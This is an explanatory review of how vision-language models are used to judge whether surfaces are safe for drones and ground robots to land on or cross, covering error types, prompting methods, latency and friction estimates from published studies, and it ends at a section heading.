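# Vision-language models as judges of surface safety: accuracy, failures in unfamiliar scenes, and checks before control

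## What it means to judge a surface safe

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text and answers in text. Robotics researchers have begun to use VLMs to judge surfaces. They show the model a picture of a roof, a field or a puddle and ask whether a particular machine may land on it or cross it. The model's verdict may be a label, a score or a ranking of several surfaces.

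A delivery drone with a failing battery over a town might be able to reach a warehouse roof, an empty stretch of road or a still pond. All three are level and smooth, so software that searches for flat ground will propose all three. The roof is probably safe, but a lorry could be on the road in twenty seconds, and the pond would destroy the drone. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study of emergency landings in a simulated city, repeats an earlier survey's warning that a program that detects only flatness mistakes still water for a landing site. Because the three surfaces have similar shapes, telling them apart requires knowing what roofs, roads and ponds are.

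A VLM might supply that knowledge because of its design and training. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba with a typical three-part design. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of numerical features. A small network then compresses each two-by-two block of features into one "visual token", a list of numbers in the format that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model produces an answer from these tokens and the written question. No part of this design measures distance, so the model infers any answer about slope or depth from appearance.

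The case for trusting such inferences rests on the training data. *RT-2* (2023), an early project to control robots with a VLM, argued that developers train the best models on billions of words and images from the web, and that robot data is unlikely to reach that scale soon. People have written a great deal about what water does to electronics and what drives along roads, so a model can learn about these hazards without any drone being lost. *RT-2* also found that web training helped the robot use its existing physical skills in new situations but did not teach it new skills.

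*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a road where a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear. A sensor that measures free space detects no problem with the lane, but a VLM can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. Waymo uses the example to explain what its design is for and gives no test result with it.

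### Hazards of shape and hazards of meaning

A geometric hazard is a danger visible in shape alone, such as a slope, a step or a solid obstacle. A semantic hazard depends on what a thing is or how people use it. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site Selection* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a flat lawn full of people, a smooth car park with moving traffic, and a school playground, which is dangerous to land on at ten on a weekday morning but may be acceptable at midnight. The playground's shape and its satellite photograph are the same at both times, so the paper's system also gives the model the time of day and a list of nearby places from a map.

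On roads, too, a smooth surface may not be safe to drive on, because a closed lane can be as smooth as an open one. In July 2026 Waymo filed a recall with the US road safety regulator because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo listed failure to recognise the zone as one of the causes.

Knowing what a surface is can also show that it is safe to cross when its shape suggests otherwise. Tall grass looks like a wall to lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, but a heavy robot can push through it. In *PIVOT*, Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drove a wheeled robot along a 1,277-metre route with a planner that used only geometry. A human had to take over 11 times, and in eight of those cases the robot had stopped at ground it could have crossed. On the grassy stretch, it covered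 only 12.3% of the distance by itself.

Whether ground is safe also depends on the machine. Roboticists use the word traversability for how easily and safely a particular robot can cross a piece of ground. *TravKAN* (2026) specifies that this means crossing without getting stuck, tipping over or suffering damage. *Towards Zero-Shot Terrain Traversability Estimation* (Germann, Mints and Neubert, 2025) accounts for the type of robot in its dataset of 195 images, which contain 254 puddles and other bodies of water. Seven people rated each one twice, once for a wheeled robot (the Clearpath Husky A200) and once for a legged one (the Unitree B1). A legged robot can sometimes step over a soft patch that a wheeled robot has to roll through. The depth of the water and the firmness of the bottom are mostly hidden from both.

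Whether a surface is safe also depends on the action. A landing spot must bear the machine's full weight and have clear air above it. A crossing needs grip and support the whole way, so a roof that is good for landing may be useless as a route. Studies also define "safe" differently. Ortiz and colleagues mean a flat area with no people or obstacles nearby, which protects bystanders as well as the drone. Germann and colleagues asked their raters only whether the robot would get stuck or damaged. An accuracy figure from one study is therefore a poor guide to performance in the other, even if the models were the same.

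### Earlier ways of assessing terrain

The oldest approach uses geometry. The robot scans the ground with a depth camera or lidar and stores a height for each cell of a grid. Software can then fit a plane to the points in and around a cell. The tilt of the plane gives the slope, the scatter of the points about it gives the roughness, and the height difference between neighbouring cells gives the step. *A Survey of Traversability Estimation for Mobile Robots* (Sevastopoulos and Konstantopoulos, 2022) describes many variants. These methods are fast, and an engineer can see why a cell failed. But as the pond and the tall grass show, geometric measurements don't identify what a surface is, and *Tele-Traversability* (2026) still lists this as the reason they are seldom enough alone.

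In segmentation, a neural network assigns every pixel to a class such as grass, gravel or water, and the engineer gives each class a penalty for crossing it. One system in the survey sorts images of Mars into 17 kinds of terrain. Training the network takes many hand-labelled images, and the result is sensitive to changes of season, terrain and sensor. The fixed list of classes is also a problem, because a robot with a single penalty for "puddle" will treat a shallow puddle on rock the same as a deep one on mud.

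A third family of methods dispenses with most of the labelling by letting the robot learn from its own driving. Some researchers projected a legged robot's footholds back into its earlier camera images, to mark ground that had held; others used the sound of the wheels. Mattamala and Frey (2025), in *Wild Visual Navigation*, needed less than five minutes of driving by a human operator. Their system compares the velocity the robot was told to reach with the velocity it did reach:

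error = ½ [(commanded forward speed − actual)² + (commanded sideways speed − actual)²]

A smooth curve then converts the error into a score between 0 and 1. The score is near 1 where the robot moves as commanded and near 0 where it bogs down. A small network learns to predict the score from the camera image.

A robot learns this way only about ground it has touched, and operators don't want to drive it into hazards such as ponds to collect negative examples. Mattamala and Frey's system starts by scoring untouched ground as impassable, then estimates how far to trust that score from how closely the ground resembles what the robot has already driven over. Related methods treat anything unfamiliar as unsafe, which is cautious but also stops the robot when the unfamiliar thing is harmless.

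A VLM is attractive here because engineers can use it zero-shot (without training it on examples of the task) and describe the machine, the action and the hazards in ordinary words instead of a list of classes. They still have to measure whether its answers are good enough.

### Two kinds of error

A false acceptance is an unsafe surface that the system judges safe. A false rejection is a safe surface that it judges unsafe. Waymo's robotaxis provided what look like examples of both on flooded streets in 2026. In spring, an empty robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after a car drove directly into a flooded road* (2026). In November, another stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk while other cars drove around it, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis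 get stuck on flooded streets* (2026). It is unclear whether that car was unable to continue or its system stopped it, so calling this a false rejection is a guess.

The costs are lopsided. A drone that wrongly accepts a pond is gone, while one that wrongly rejects a roof usually loses some time and battery. Suppose a false acceptance costs A, a false rejection costs R, and the probability that the surface is unsafe is p. Accepting has the lower expected cost when

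p × A < (1 − p) × R, or equivalently p < R / (A + R).

If accepting an unsafe surface is 99 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the drone should accept a surface only when the probability that it is unsafe is below 1%. But the harm of a false rejection varies. With thirty seconds of battery left, rejecting a usable roof may mean falling on the street. If a false acceptance is then only three times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold rises to 25%, so a system with one fixed threshold cannot be right in both situations.

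Studies usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted surfaces that really are safe, and recall is the share of safe surfaces that the system accepts. Here are invented counts for 100 surfaces:

| | Really safe (60) | Really unsafe (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts (50) | 45 | 5 false acceptances |
| Model rejects (50) | 15 false rejections | 35 |

Precision is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Recall is 45 out of 60, or 75%. The chance of accepting an unsafe surface is a separate figure, 5 out of 40, or 12.5%.

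Precision also depends on the share of surfaces that are safe. Suppose the same model is used in a place where only 200 of 1,000 surfaces are safe. If it accepts safe and unsafe surfaces at the same rates as before, it will accept 150 of the safe ones and 100 of the 800 unsafe ones, so its precision will fall to 60%. A builder who reads "90% precision" therefore needs to know what share of the test surfaces were safe.

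Models differ considerably in how they balance precision and recall. Hua and colleagues tested five on aerial images of Potsdam in Germany, where people had marked 57% of the candidate sites as suitable. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 96.7% precision but only 50.9% recall, so it was almost always right when it accepted a site but rejected about half of the suitable ones. Grok-4.20 had 75.5% precision and 70.2% recall, so it found more of the suitable sites, but about a quarter of those it accepted were unsuitable. That makes it clearly the worse choice for a drone with enough battery to keep searching. Both models, like those in most published tests, are older than the best models of December 2026.

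The phrase "false positive" can be confusing because papers use it for opposite mistakes. Hua and colleagues use it for an unsuitable site that was accepted, while Jiao and colleagues use it for an unnecessary stop.

Any such figure holds for scenes like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the scenes on which engineers trained, tuned or calibrated a system and the scenes it meets in use. Hua and colleagues encountered it in the segmentation step before their VLM. Their type of segmentation network works well on sharp aerial photographs, at 5 centimetres to a pixel. In satellite images at 30 centimetres to a pixel, fine texture is blurred, and the network labelled dense forest as soil. Since the system counted bare ground as suitable for landing, this mistake could lead it to select treetops as candidate sites.

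A VLM can also hallucinate, that is, describe something that is not in the scene. It might report a painted helipad on a bare roof, which makes false acceptance more likely, or people on an empty roof, which makes false rejection more likely. In both cases the explanation reads as fluently as a correct one.

### From image to controller

Because of these errors, few designers connect the model's answer directly to the motors. Ortiz and colleagues considered letting the model choose a landing place from the raw image but rejected the idea as too risky, citing hallucinations, inconsistent answers and sudden delays. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes VLMs as good at high-level reasoning but too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to work alone. Waymo leaves split-second decisions to a faster system that combines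 several sensors.

Usually, a depth or segmentation method first picks out candidate regions of the image, and the vision-language model then judges whether each one is safe. The model only has to judge those regions, so it can't approve a good roof that the first method missed. It should, however, reject ponds that the first method mistook for flat ground.

The system then checks the verdict. A drone may fly closer and query the model again, or compare the verdict with a lidar measurement. The system may also require a score above a threshold, which engineers can set from past examples using conformal prediction. A runtime monitor, which tracks the system during operation, can raise an alarm when the outputs look untrustworthy. Some systems allow abstention, where the model gives no verdict and requests more evidence or help. If nothing passes, the machine needs a fallback, such as stopping,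 hovering or landing elsewhere, though a drone with a failing battery cannot hover safely for long.

The controller acts only after this. The verdict identifies a patch of pixels, but the controller needs positions in metres. It may also need limits on its commands, for instance from a control barrier function, which alters the commands to keep the robot inside a safe region.

A system can judge a surface correctly and still fail to act on that judgement. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes how one of its cars met flood water in San Antonio on 20 April, on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that it might not be able to cross the water, but it only slowed down and drove in. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so outsiders cannot tell which component was at fault. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, the company used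 weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when they might flood.

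## How to put the question to the model

How engineers put the question can affect a verdict as much as which model they use. In *Visual Prompt Based Reasoning for Offroad Mapping and Navigation using Multimodal LLMs*, Nasser, Abdel Madjid and colleagues (2026) asked a small VLM called Ivy-VL which parts of a few off-road scenes a car could drive on. Across twelve combinations of picture format and wording, the model's average score ranged from 0.2 to 4.0 out of 5. The average for ChatGPT-4o, a much larger model, varied less, from 2.6 to 4.4.

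### What to show the model

The simplest choice is to send the whole camera image. It includes the surroundings that often decide whether a surface is safe, but small details may be illegible. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) describes ROAM, a system that guided a four-legged robot along hiking trails in the Swiss Alps using gpt-4-vision-preview, a model from 2023. ROAM shrinks each image to 640 by 427 pixels, and its wide-angle camera makes signs look tiny, so a separate detector looks for them. When it finds one, the robot pauses and ROAM sends the VLM a close-up of the sign along with the full view. A close-up alone would lose the context, and the same trade-off between detail and context affects landing verdicts.

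The answer has to refer to places in the image, and VLMs are poor at giving coordinates. Many researchers therefore print numbers on the image and ask the model to choose among them. An early example, *CoNVOI* (Sathyamoorthy, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2024), used lidar to find open ground and put numbers only there. GPT-4V or Gemini then picked the numbers that made up a suitable path, such as one that stayed on the pavement. Across four kinds of scene, 0% to 17% of the paths were unacceptable, for example because they ran through an obstacle or along a road that might have traffic. When the numbers also covered obstacles, the range was 19% to 91%. The models of 2024 were evidently much better at choosing among clear spots than at identifying them.

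Nasser and colleagues number whole regions instead of points. Their method works as follows:

1. SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, receives a grid of points on the image and outlines the region around each one. Such an outline is called a mask.
2. Software merges masks that largely overlap, discards small ones and prints a number at the centre of each of the rest.
3. The VLM receives the numbered image beside the original. The prompt lists drivable surfaces such as dirt, gravel and asphalt, and asks for the numbers of the obstacle-free regions that match.
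4. The software converts the chosen masks into a map of drivable ground, and an ordinary planner finds a route across it.
5. SAM2 follows the chosen regions from frame to frame, and the system queries the VLM again only when it loses track of them.

The usual score for such a map is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the map and a reference answer share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1. On 2,957 images from a simulator, GPT-5 Mini averaged 0.73, ChatGPT-4o 0.56 and three small models between 0.44 and 0.52. The researchers made the reference answers by clicking on SAM2's own masks, so these scores mostly reflect which numbers the VLM picked and hardly reflect how well the outlines fitted the ground.

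Nasser and colleagues compared their method on real photographs with PathFormer, a network trained to find trails. Their method scored higher on two datasets, 0.91 to 0.79 and 0.81 to 0.64, although the 0.81 is the best of five runs. On the third, where the drivable area has few distinguishing features, it scored 0.35 to PathFormer's 0.90, which the researchers blame on low image resolution. PathFormer had the higher average, 0.78 to 0.69.

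They also let the system drive a simulated off-road vehicle. The vehicle reached two goals every time, but on the way to a third it got stuck in ditches that the VLM had not treated as obstacles. The researchers then moved the starting point back to give the vehicle a longer run-up, and it got through in two of five attempts. The VLM's failures to flag the ditches look like false acceptances, though the researchers do not count them as such.

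Another limitation of numbered masks is that each gets a single verdict. If SAM2 draws one outline around a puddle and the mud beside it, the VLM cannot accept the mud and reject the puddle.

ROAM dispenses with numbers. The VLM names the kinds of terrain and objects it sees and gives each a risk from 0 to 1, and a segmentation network then looks for those names in the image. For each pixel, the network estimates the probability of each name, and the system computes

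risk = sum over all names of (risk of the name × probability of the name).

Suppose the VLM gives "path" a risk of 0.1, "grass" 0.5 and "lake" 1.0. A pixel that is 70% likely to be path, 20% grass and 10% lake has a risk of 0.07 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.27. The system also adds a category called "other", with a risk of 1.0, so ground that matches none of the names counts as dangerous.

Miki and colleagues compared this with other ways of using a VLM to find a path to a goal in 27 scenes. They measured how much of each path lay on ground that a person had marked as safe:

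| How the path was made | Share of path on safe ground |
|---|---|
| VLM gives pixel coordinates | 67–71% |
| VLM picks a sequence of numbers | 64–88% |
| Straight line to the goal, no VLM | 90% |
| VLM names terrain and risks, planner finds the path | 99% |

A straight line beat every method in which the VLM chose the route. This is evidence against asking a VLM to draw routes, but it is weaker evidence against numbered masks. Nasser and colleagues ask the VLM only which regions are drivable and leave the route to a planner, and the comparison did not include that arrangement.

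Naming the terrain also makes the system depend on the segmentation network. Operators intervened five times during ROAM's two hikes, which covered 12.5 km. Miki and colleagues attribute four of these interventions mainly to segmentation. In one case the VLM correctly listed a fence as high risk, but the network did not detect the fence in the image and the robot walked into it.

### What to tell the model

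Most prompts describe the robot, since stairs stop some robots and not others. ROAM's prompt specifies that the robot can handle stairs and rocky paths but cannot cross water or leap over large obstacles. *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (2026) gives a VLM a description of the robot and some sample images, and has it score every type of terrain for that robot only once, before the robot sets off.

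However, a model may not use the description well. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Traversability Representations for Adaptive Visual Navigation*, tested this with 13,580 tasks, each combining an image, a type of robot and an instruction about where to go. The robot could not take the route in 1,812 of them. InternVL2.5-8B, a fairly small open model with no training on the task, judged 65.9% of these impossible routes to be possible. Its overall accuracy was 88.4%, only 1.7 percentage points higher than the 86.7% a program would have scored by always answering "possible".

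Chen and colleagues then trained a related model on about 639,000 examples. Its rate of false acceptance fell to zero, but it refused 4.2% of the routes the robot could take. These results are excellent, though the test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the results don't measure how well the model would do in unfamiliar places. It is also unclear how much a larger model without this training would have improved on InternVL2.5-8B.

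The prompt must also explain the rating scale, because a score of 0.3 means little without reference points. *ZeST* (Gummadi, Gasparino and colleagues, 2025) includes example scores for grass, flat ground and obstacles. Jiao and colleagues ask for separate scores for vibration, power use and wheel slip. ROAM separates risk from preference, which lets the VLM mark grass as undesirable but not dangerous. The robot could therefore cross the grass when the researchers blocked a path with barriers.

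The exact words seem to matter less than one might fear, at least for a recent model. Miki and colleagues tested variations of ROAM's prompt with Gemini 3.5 Flash on 372 simulated scenes and 12 photographs containing signs. The table shows the IoU between the resulting maps and the reference answers:

| Prompt | Simulated scenes | Photographs with signs |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.83 | 0.90 |
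| Synonyms, such as "danger level" for "risk" | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Generic description of the robot | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| No guidelines on naming terrain or following signs | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Fixed list of 55 terrain types, no VLM | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Describing the robot may have had little effect only because few of these scenes would have been safe for one robot and unsafe for another. Twelve photographs are also too few to conclude much about signs.

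Software has to read the answer, so engineers usually ask for bare numbers or a fixed format such as JSON. They must also decide how many regions the model may choose. In Nasser and colleagues' test, small models did better when the prompt asked for exactly one. Aquila-VL-2B, for example, averaged 2.8 out of 5 when asked for one region and 1.1 when allowed several. But the scoring was lenient when a model wrongly accepted a region, and an answer that included both a usable trail and a pile of rocks still earned half a mark.

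A prompt that demands exactly one region also leaves the model no way to report that none is safe. Gummadi and colleagues report that when they ran CoNVOI as a comparison in a cluttered indoor space, GPT-4o found no clear path among those offered and picked one anyway. *CATNAV* (Potnis, Affonso and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by inviting the model to answer "none" if it sees no safe path. Chen and colleagues' model can refuse a route and give a reason. Allowing the model to abstain is easy and there seems to be little reason not to, but the rest of the system then needs a way to handle an abstention.

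Engineers disagree about whether to show the model its earlier answers. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues found that after a run of similar images their models began to return patterns such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 regardless of the scene, so they added an instruction to disregard everything earlier. ROAM instead feeds back the VLM's last three summaries of the situation. Without them, the VLM raised a path's risk rating when a construction sign was in view but lowered it once the sign was out of view. A reasonable compromise might be to pass on facts such as "the sign closed this path" and leave out the old verdicts, but neither group tested that.

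### Combining repeated answers

A VLM may answer the same question differently each time, and a robot usually sees a patch of ground several times as it approaches. Gummadi and colleagues' system, ZeST, treats each answer as a noisy measurement. It divides the image into numbered regions, and GPT-4o scores each one for traversability, with higher scores for easier ground. The scores accumulate in the matching cells of a three-dimensional map.

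For each cell, ZeST estimates an average score and how much the scores vary. The average starts at a default value and moves as answers arrive:

average = (k × default + n × mean of the n answers) / (k + n)

Here k is the number of answers the default counts as. If the default is 0.5 and k is 1, four answers with a mean of 0.8 give (0.5 + 3.2) / 5 = 0.74. ZeST updates the variation in a similar way, using a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. The result is a probability curve for the cell's score, which is wide if there are few answers or they disagree.

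ZeST then plans with the expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk. This is the average score over a chosen fraction of the worst cases:

expected shortfall = average of the scores below q,

where q is the score that marks off, say, the worst 20%. Suppose that the model rates two patches ten times each. The gravel gets 0.7 eight times and 0.6 twice, for an average of 0.68. The dark, smooth patch gets 0.9 eight times and 0.2 twice, for an average of 0.76. A planner that uses averages will choose the dark patch. But the expected shortfall over the worst 20% is 0.6 for the gravel and only 0.2 for the dark patch, so ZeST would prefer the gravel. (ZeST calculates the shortfall from the fitted curve instead of the raw answers, but the idea is the same.) The planner also adds a cost for cells that the robot has rarely observed, and the controller slows down there.

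This protects the robot against errors that vary from one answer to the next, but not against consistent errors. If GPT-4o mistakes a still pond for wet tarmac in every frame, the answers will agree, the curve will narrow, and the map will wrongly mark the pond as safe with high confidence. Views from new angles may correct the mistake, but ten answers from one model carry much less information than ten independent measurements.

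### Coping with slow answers

GPT-4o usually took between 1 and 2.5 seconds to answer ZeST's queries, and sometimes up to 5. GPT-5 Mini, the most accurate model in Nasser and colleagues' test, averaged 11.9 seconds. A robot moving at a metre per second travels almost 12 metres in that time. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues limited their robots to 0.3 metres per second because replies took 3 to 5 seconds.

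One remedy is to query the VLM less often. Jiao and colleagues query it only when their geometric planner cannot find a route. CoNVOI extends the last path in a straight line while the scene type stays the same and the ground ahead looks paved, which roughly halves the number of queries in places such as corridors.

CATNAV, a system by Potnis and colleagues, reuses earlier risk ratings when a new scene resembles ones it has already processed. A VLM, Gemini 3.0 Flash, lists the objects in a scene and rates the risk of each for the particular robot. The system stores this list with 768 numbers that another model, CLIP, computes from the image. Images with similar content get similar numbers. The system then compares each new frame's numbers with the stored sets, on a distance scale from 0 (identical) to 2. If the nearest stored scene is within 0.55, the system averages the risks from the five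 nearest scenes instead of querying the VLM.

In about two hours of driving, CATNAV made 9 scene queries at this setting. With a threshold of 0.1, at which nearly every frame counted as new, it made 125. The 85.7% reduction that Potnis and colleagues report matches the fall in the rate of scene queries between these two settings. The total number of queries fell by less, from 420 to 166 (about 60%), because CATNAV also uses the VLM to choose among candidate paths and does not cache those answers.

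Two scenes may look alike but differ in the hazard. A dry path and the same path under a thin sheet of ice could easily have similar fingerprints, and CATNAV would then reuse a list that contains "path" and "grass" but not "ice". Since its segmentation network searches only for the names on the list, it would probably label the ice as path. Leaving the ice unlabelled would be no better, because CATNAV gives unlabelled pixels a cost of zero. Potnis and colleagues counted the queries that the cache saved but did not measure how often a reused verdict was wrong for the new scene. Anyone who reuses verdicts this way should test the method on pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard, and should give unlabelled pixels the maximum risk, as ROAM does.

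Another approach is to run a slow model and a fast one side by side. In ROAM, the VLM updates its list of names and risks every ten seconds, while the segmentation network applies the current list to new images six times a second. LaTraNav, by Chen and colleagues, links the two models more closely. Its VLM produces a goal point and an internal numerical description of where this particular robot may go. A small planning network combines both with the latest camera image to generate a path, and reuses the goal point and description until the VLM finishes its next update.

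LaTraNav sends the internal description because a mask of drivable pixels goes out of date as soon as the camera moves. On the test images, the system succeeded in 64.0% of the feasible tasks with the internal description and 59.8% with a mask. Success meant that the path ended near the goal and stayed almost entirely on permitted ground. Running the two models in parallel raised the rate of path updates from 1.2 to 7.3 per second, but the VLM still delivered only 1.2 updates per second. The robot can steer around obstacles sooner, but it may not react for a second or more to a hazard that requires the VLM's judgement. The robots also relied on a workstation with a data-centre GPU, which few machines could carry.

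Saucedo, Kunnath and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid the delay by using CLIPSeg, a model that scores how well each pixel matches a phrase. It does not answer in text, so it is not a VLM in the sense used here, and it cannot reason about a particular robot. TRACE gives it phrases for good ground, such as "trail" and "clear path", and for bad ground, such as "fallen log" and "rock". For each pixel, the system adds up the scores in each group, giving totals P and N, and computes

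traversability = (1 + P) / (2 + P + N) × [1 − 2 / (2 + P + N)].

The first part is the balance of the evidence, and the part in square brackets reduces the result when there is little evidence of either kind. If P is 2 and N is 0.5, the traversability is 0.67 × 0.56 = 0.37. If P and N are both zero, the traversability is zero, so TRACE, like ROAM, does not treat unrecognised ground as safe.

To turn these values into constraints on the robot's motion, TRACE projects them onto measurements from a depth sensor and keeps the points whose values are above a threshold. It divides the ground ahead into strips, finds the left and right edges of the remaining points in each, and fits a smooth curve along each side. The controller then plans movements that keep the robot between the curves. These constraints are soft, so the controller can cross a curve but is penalized for doing so. Two curves cannot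 represent a hole or puddle in the middle of the trail, so the robot needs some other way to avoid those.

### What the trials counted

Most of these systems have driven or walked somewhere, but the trials were small and mainly recorded whether the robot arrived:

| System | Trials | Result | Comparison | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNVOI (Sathyamoorthy and colleagues) | Four kinds of scene | 0–17% of paths unacceptable | 19–91% with numbers on obstacles too | Nearly: counted unacceptable paths |
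| Numbered masks (Nasser and colleagues) | 15 simulated drives | 12 reached the goal | None | Not counted |
| ZeST (Gummadi and colleagues) | 15 runs on two courses | 15 reached the goal | NoMaD 8, CoNVOI 5 | Not counted |
| CATNAV (Potnis and colleagues) | 50 runs on five tasks | 34 reached the goal | OmniVLA 29 | Not counted |
| ROAM (Miki and colleagues) | Two hikes | Autonomous for 97% and 98% of the time | None on the hikes | Not counted |
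| LaTraNav (Chen and colleagues) | Runs on two robots, number not given | 94% success, VLM and planner in parallel | 96% with the two in turn | Counted on images: 0 of 1,812 |
| TRACE (Saucedo and colleagues) | Two forest drives | No success rate | None on the drives | Not counted |

NoMaD and OmniVLA are networks trained to navigate directly from images. ZeST's lead over NoMaD and CoNVOI is large, but it was measured on only two courses, and Gummadi and colleagues changed CoNVOI's prompt for the test. They also compared whole systems, so we cannot tell how much the expected shortfall contributed. CATNAV's lead over OmniVLA is small enough to be due to chance. In the four tasks for which Potnis and colleagues report collisions, each system had six collisions in 40 runs.

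Whether a robot reaches its destination is a poor substitute for a count of false acceptances. A robot can cross ice without slipping and be recorded as a success, or fail because it got lost on safe ground. Saucedo and colleagues report that the ground TRACE favours barely overlaps with obstacles, with an IoU of 0.002. But IoU can also be low because obstacles cover little of the image, so it does not show what share of them TRACE would accept.

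Even the zero that Chen and colleagues report covers only the decision whether to attempt a route. Of the paths LaTraNav drew for routes it had accepted, 21% strayed noticeably outside the permitted ground, meaning that their share of points outside it was more than five percentage points higher than the reference path's. A system can therefore correctly judge that a safe route exists and still send the robot over the wrong surface.

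## Judging friction, depth and softness from an image

Whether a robot can cross a surface depends on how well its wheels grip, how far they sink and how deep any water is. A camera records the light that the surface reflects, which gives some evidence of these properties. Ruts suggest soft mud, and a kerb just visible through a puddle suggests shallow water. But murky water hides the bottom, and no improvement in the model will change that. When a judgement is wrong, an engineer needs to know whether the model misread the image or the image lacked the information needed. A better model may fix a misreading, but missing information has to come from another sensor or from touching the ground.

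### Rating puddles

The water-crossing study by Germann and colleagues faced both problems. Its photographs came from the web, the researchers' own cameras and two public off-road datasets. Seven raters scored 508 cases, one for each pairing of 254 bodies of water with two robots, as 1 (smooth), 2 (rough), 3 (bumpy) or 4 (not navigable).

The researchers then asked four VLMs for the same ratings. One was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the other three were small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on a robot's own computer. The researchers outlined the water in the images by hand. A working system would have to find the water itself, which would add errors.

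The study reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each rating:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An answer counts as correct here if it matches the human rating. A precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.44 give an F1 of 0.51. No model had an F1 above 0.51 on any of the four ratings, and Germann and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for practical use.

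Some of the failures clearly come from the models. The small models gave different ratings for the same picture of water when the researchers reworded the prompt or changed the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. With some prompts, models returned text with no usable ratings.

Other errors are harder to attribute, because the human raters were also guessing at depth and firmness. The standard deviation of the seven ratings was below 1.0 in most cases, which Germann and colleagues consider a reasonable consensus. That threshold is loose for a four-point scale. If three people rate a puddle 2, two rate it 3 and two rate it 4, the standard deviation is only 0.83, even though three of them think the crossing is rough and two would forbid it.

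Nobody drove a robot through the water to check the ratings, so a model could lose marks for a correct answer. Scoring each person against the other six, as the researchers scored the models, would be a simple way to separate the limits of the photographs from those of the models. The photographs would be the main limit if people also scored about 0.5, and the models would be if people scored 0.8. The study reports only how widely people's ratings spread, so the F1 score of 0.51 could reflect either limit. F1 also ignores the size and direction of a mistake, so calling an impassable pond "smooth" counts the same as calling it "bumpy".

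### Estimating friction from similar surfaces

Friction is easier to study than the depth of a puddle because engineers can measure it. The coefficient of friction is the force needed to slide one surface over another, divided by the force that presses them together. It sets the shortest distance in which a vehicle can brake on level ground:

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × friction coefficient × 9.81),

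with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. At 10 metres per second, a car needs about 6.4 metres to stop if the coefficient is 0.8, and 64 metres if it is 0.08.

Borca-Tasciuc, Sharma and Djeumou (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Classes*, point out that dry asphalt and black ice can look alike even though their friction differs by about a factor of ten. A picture of a dark, smooth road could therefore show either surface, and averaging the two friction coefficients gives a value that is wrong for both. With the numbers above, the average is 0.44, which implies a stopping distance of 12 metres, longer than necessary on asphalt and dangerously short on ice.

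A VLM asked for a friction coefficient has to produce a number from whatever it absorbed in training. Peng, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Friction-Aware Safety Locomotion for Wheeled-legged Robots using Vision Language Models*, give GPT-4o some reference values first:

1. The researchers assemble a library of 129 photographs of 43 walkable surfaces with known friction, plus 94 text entries. One entry gives 0.44 for wrought iron on wrought iron.
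2. CLIP, the model that CATNAV uses to compare scenes, turns every photograph and text entry into a list of numbers in advance.
3. When the robot photographs the ground, CLIP processes the new picture too. Software finds the library photographs and text entries whose numbers are most similar.
4. GPT-4o receives these references with the new picture and returns a friction coefficient.

This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, needs no training and no new friction measurements, but each estimate takes about 5 seconds. It is also weak in the hardest cases, because the software chooses references by appearance. A photograph of black ice might well retrieve the friction of asphalt.

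Peng and colleagues repeated the friction estimate ten times for each surface. Rubber averaged 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.03, anti-slip tape 0.74 with 0.08, and grass 0.59 with 0.18. If the estimates for grass follow a bell curve, about a third of them fall below 0.41 or above 0.77. Those values imply stopping distances of 12.4 and 6.6 metres at 10 metres per second, so a single estimate for grass is a weak basis for planning. The small spread for rubber shows only that the estimates were consistent. The researchers concede that the estimates may not be very precise but argue that they reliably show whether a floor is slippery.

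Their test robot balances on a wheel. If the wheel slips, the robot has no other foot to catch itself with, so it benefits from slowing down in advance. The researchers trained a controller in simulation to take the friction estimate as an input, and deliberately added errors to the estimate during training. The robot tended to fall when the estimate was too high, but only followed its intended path less closely when the estimate was too low. This is a good reason to lower any friction estimate slightly before using it.

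The plan was to run 15 tests on the physical robot, three for each of five combinations of wheel and surface. The results table instead lists 17 runs for the friction-aware controller, all successful, and 14 for a standard controller that does not account for friction, of which 12 succeeded. Both controllers succeeded in every run on four of the five combinations. They differed only with a smooth wheel on wood, the most slippery pairing, where the friction-aware controller succeeded in all five runs and the standard one failed in both of its runs.

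Seven runs on one surface are weak evidence, and the two controllers differed in more than their knowledge of friction. A fairer comparison would have used the same learned controller with a fixed, pessimistic friction value. If that had also kept the robot upright, the camera and GPT-4o would have let it move faster on floors with good grip without making it safer on slippery ones.

The tests with two wheels also show that a photograph of the ground is not enough to determine friction, because friction depends on both surfaces in contact and the photograph shows only one. A prompt that describes the robot should therefore mention its tyres or feet.

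### Combining several guesses about a material

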